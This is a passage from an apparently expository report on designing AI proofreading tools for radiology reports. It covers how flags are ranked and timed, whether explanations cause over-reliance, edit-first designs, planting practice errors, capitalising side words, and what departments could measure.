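This scheme ranks flags by how reliable they are, not by how serious the errors are, so a misnumbered line would interrupt the radiologist while a denied fracture would only produce a prompt. The Kunming researchers did not grade their errors by severity. A hospital could interrupt only for serious errors that the AI usually flags correctly, such as a wrong side. It could show a possible denied fracture prominently at sign-off without a pop-up.

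Nobody appears to have tested ranked flags on radiologists who use a report checker. Ranking is likely to create a new form of complacency. A radiologist who knows that serious errors cause a pop-up may assume that a report without one has no serious error, although the checker could have missed an error or ranked it too low. Hard stops would be riskier for reports than for prescriptions if a false flag could keep a correct report from the doctor waiting for it.

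### Choosing when flags appear

Kim and colleagues suggest running the checker in the background after dictation and showing its flags at different times depending on the patient's situation. In emergency and intensive care, radiologists would see flags almost immediately. For routine inpatients, the flags could wait until shortly before discharge. For outpatients, the software could show them in a batch before the next appointment.

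The AI could interrupt radiologists only when waiting would be dangerous. It could hold outpatient flags for a quiet moment, when a radiologist could deal with them together without leaving a scan half read. Kim and colleagues have not tested this schedule. Each flag could take longer to check, because the radiologist may have forgotten the image by the time a batch arrives and need to reopen it.

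Kim and colleagues also want radiologists to see flags before sign-off, which is hard to do if the flags arrive in batches days later. Radiologists would have to either delay signing outpatient reports or correct them with addenda, perhaps after the patient's doctor has acted on the original. The urgency of the scan is also an imperfect guide to how soon a flag should appear. An outpatient's report that names the wrong knee can lead a surgeon to plan the wrong operation, so a flag for a wrong side should appear at once for every patient. Batches would suit spelling mistakes better.

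Slow feedback, such as a list of last week's mistakes, might also teach radiologists less. The radiologists in Wuhan who said they had become more careful saw each pop-up within seconds of submitting the report.

### Showing the reason for a flag

Kim and colleagues built a review screen that shows the report on the left and the suspected error on the right, with an explanation of why the model flagged it. The reviewer accepts or rejects the flag with one click. The explanation can save time because the radiologist doesn't have to work out what the problem might be.

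Radiologists seem to like such explanations. In the Kunming study, three radiologists gave Qwen3's explanations for 300 reports an average rating of 4.57 out of 5. They rated explanations of factual errors slightly higher (4.63) than those of interpretive errors (4.49). But they rated the explanations in a separate exercise, without using them to decide whether to change a report. The ratings don't show whether an explanation helps a radiologist reject a false flag or makes the false flag more convincing.

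An experiment outside medicine suggests that giving reasons for an AI's advice does little to stop people from following it when it is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, giving the expected cut in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour as reasons. For a quarter of the meals, the researchers made it overlook the main source of carbohydrates and suggest replacing something else.

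On those meals, people without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and reasons did so 8% of the time, although they could have noticed that its list left out the most important ingredient. No group saw suggestions without reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether the reasons helped or hurt. Radiologists would face a similar situation if a checker flagged a harmless phrase in the findings and missed a left-right error in the impression.

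Buçinca and colleagues think people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. If radiologists do the same, they may accept more flags, including false ones.

A reason for a flag is most useful when the radiologist can check it at a glance. For example, if the order lists the left wrist and the impression lists the right, the radiologist only has to compare two pieces of text. A paragraph on why a shadow deserves a stronger term in the impression is harder to check, because the radiologist can compare it only with the image. To find out whether reasons improve radiologists' judgment or only make them agree with the AI more often, researchers could show them the same mixture of correct and false flags with and without reasons. If their judgment improved, they would accept more of the correct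 flags and no more of the false ones.

### Making radiologists edit first

Buçinca and colleagues also tried to make people think before they agreed with the AI. They tested three designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions:

- People answered on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

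On meals where the AI was wrong, people using these designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. People with no AI did better still, at 49%. The three designs did not differ significantly. Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing people to think made almost no difference to their score (57%, compared with 56%).

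People also tended to like and trust the AI less in the designs where they did better when it was wrong, so a hospital that let its radiologists vote on the design might choose the one that protects them least. On average, people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the designs. The waiting design would be impractical for reports, because a 30-second delay on each of 80 reports a day would add 40 minutes.

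In a later study, *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's.

| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had marked | 71% | 65% |
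| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Correct overall | 91% | 90% |

The middle two rows cover only findings on which experts usually agree. Answering first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The small differences in accuracy could be due to chance because there were so few participants. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so the extra step did not noticeably slow them down.

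The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They also found the AI less useful. Radiologists may be more willing to correct a finished report, because a wrong word is usually a slip, while a finding on an X-ray is a judgment they may want to defend. If they were just as reluctant, an edit-first checker would achieve little. In Wuhan, where the checker runs only after the radiologist submits the report, errors fell sharply, which suggests that radiologists corrected many of the mistakes it flagged.

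The Wuhan checker is the closest thing in daily use to an edit-first design, but Pan and colleagues did not compare it with flags that appear during dictation. The checker also requires less thought than the experiments did, because a radiologist can submit a report without rereading it, while participants in both experiments had to commit to an answer.

A stricter design could require the radiologist to enter the side and the main measurement from the image before any flags appear, and the software would then compare these entries with the text. This could catch a measurement that the radiologist had dictated wrongly throughout the report, which a text-only checker cannot do. But radiologists would have to fill in extra fields for every report, and they might soon copy the answers from the text instead of looking at the image.

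### Planting errors to keep attention up

Airport screeners have a similar problem with rare events, because they can search thousands of bags without seeing a weapon. Threat image projection software inserts a stored picture of a weapon or another prohibited item into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets feedback, and the airport can measure how many of the planted items each person finds. However, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognise some of the pictures as artificial, and that some pictures show items where no terrorist would put them because they would be too easy to find.

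The frequency of abnormalities may strongly affect how radiologists read scans. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares two readings of the same 758 mammography examinations, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists flagged 64% of the cancers and correctly passed 96% of the healthy women. When other radiologists read only these 758 examinations, without AI, they flagged 84% of the cancers but passed 67% of the healthy women. The readers and setting also differed, so the rate of cancer may not explain the whole gap.

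If proofreading works the same way, radiologists who expect more errors would find more of them and also question more sentences that are correct. These false alarms would be a smaller problem than in screening, where a false alarm means further tests for a healthy woman, because rereading a correct sentence takes only a few seconds.

But it would take many planted errors to change what radiologists expect. At 80 reports a day and the 1.4% error rate that Kim and colleagues found, a radiologist would have about six reports with real errors in a five-day week. Doubling that would require six planted errors a week. Measuring one radiologist's performance to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted errors, or two years at one a week.

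Planting errors in live medical records is hard to justify. A false sentence changes the report itself, whereas adding a picture of a gun to an airport X-ray does not change what is in the suitcase. Doctors may act on a preliminary version of the report before the radiologist signs it. Even if the software were designed to remove every planted error before signing, a fault or a copy saved at the wrong moment could leave the wrong side of the body in a patient's record. Radiologists would also have to sign text they know someone may have tampered with.

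A safer method is to plant errors in copies of old reports and mix these into a separate practice list. Researchers already use such copies to test checkers. But radiologists would know they were being tested, so the results would show how well they can proofread rather than how carefully they do it on a busy afternoon. Briefly withholding real flags, as on the randomly chosen days without a checker, would show how carefully they normally proofread without adding anything false to a record.

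### Preventing errors without warnings

A hospital can also try to stop errors from getting into the draft. These methods don't flag anything, so they produce no false alarms, and radiologists can't mistake the absence of an alert for a sign that the report is correct. At Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, the thoracic imaging division changed a setting in its dictation software so that "right" and "left" appeared in capitals. Digumarthy, Vining and colleagues (2018), in *Process improvement for reducing side discrepancies in radiology reports*, counted the reports in which the findings and the impression disagreed about the side. The last column is calculated from their figures.

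| Period | Reports | Side errors | Errors per week | Errors per 10,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change, 13 weeks | 47,876 | 33 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| After a 15-minute talk about side errors, 2 weeks | 2,976 | 7 | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| With capitals, 7 weeks | 10,657 | 6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |

The talk clearly did not help in the first two weeks. The six errors found with the capitals are no evidence of an improvement, because 10,657 reports would have contained about seven at the original rate. The error rate per report was only 18% lower than at the start. Errors per week fell by about two-thirds, but the number of reports per week also fell by more than half.

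It is unclear why there were so many fewer reports in the later periods, but the researchers may have counted them differently. Only 25,293 of the original reports mentioned a side in the impression. If the later totals included only reports of that kind, the error rate fell by more than half, from 13.0 to 5.6 per 10,000. But Digumarthy and colleagues describe the later totals as all of the division's reports, which supports the less impressive figure.

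Most of the radiologists supported the change and said that it made them check the side before signing. The reports with errors mentioned a side 7.6 times on average, so readers of long reports see many capitals, nearly all of them on correct words. Radiologists could stop noticing them over time, and seven weeks is too short to tell whether they do. The capitals also don't help when a report names the same wrong side throughout.

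Another approach is to have software copy the side from the order so that radiologists don't have to enter it. According to a project presented at RSNA (2018), doctors at the University of Pennsylvania cannot order a scan of an arm or leg without specifying the side, yet before the project, radiologists entered every side in these reports by hand. But if the order were wrong, the copied side would be wrong too, and a checker that compares the report with the order would not flag it.

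Structured reports, in which the radiologist fills in set fields, may also help. Vosshenrich and colleagues found that senior radiologists made fewer corrections to residents' structured reports than to their free-text reports. They still corrected the same words most often, including "left" and "right", so structure reduced errors without removing the most dangerous kinds. Templates can also introduce errors, such as default sentences about normal findings left in by mistake.

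### What guidance asks for and what to record

The American College of Radiology and the Royal College of Radiologists expect radiologists to proofread their reports. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* reports that the Royal College's 2024 AI guidance also recommends that future studies examine how AI affects readers' decisions, especially in difficult cases. A department that uses a report checker could contribute to this research by recording five things each month for each type of error.

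| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Flags per 100 reports | How often the checker interrupts people |
| PPV | How many of the interruptions are worth having |
| Share of correct flags that radiologists dismiss | Alert fatigue, if it rises over time |
| Time spent on each flag | Whether radiologists read flags before closing them |
| Errors found by audit in unflagged reports | What the checker and the radiologist both missed |

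The software can automatically count flags and record how long radiologists take to respond to them. These measurements would replace the review times that Kim and colleagues had to guess. Their three-pass method saves between $251 and $989 per 1,000 reports compared with a single prompt, depending on how long a flag takes to review. Very short times are a warning sign, because a radiologist who closes a flag about two conflicting sentences in half a second cannot have compared them.

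To check the PPV and the share of correct flags that are dismissed, someone other than the radiologist who dismissed them should review a sample of the dismissed flags. If the software treats every dismissed flag as false, a fatigued radiologist who closes correct flags will make the checker look less accurate than it is. Pharmacists at a teaching hospital already review overrides of very severe drug alerts. They seldom recommended a change, but doctors accepted 79.2% of their recommendations, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, so the review led to changes in treatment that the original alerts had not achieved.

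The audit of unflagged reports is the only one of the five that can reveal complacency, and it takes the most work. Auditors have to read the reports without the checker's help and compare some with the images. In the example at the start of this section, 6 of 976 unflagged reports contain an error when radiologists reread carefully and 9 of 969 when they do not. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 12,000 unflagged reports from each period. Comparing the dictated text with the version the radiologist submits measures self-editing much more efficiently.

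Even a small audit would help train radiologists. According to *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, Bernstein and colleagues found that preparing radiologists for false alarms and misses would make incorrect AI results less likely to sway them. In the example, an audit of 500 unflagged reports would find about three errors that the checker had missed. The department could show these to its radiologists every month to remind them of the checker's limits without planting errors in patients' records.
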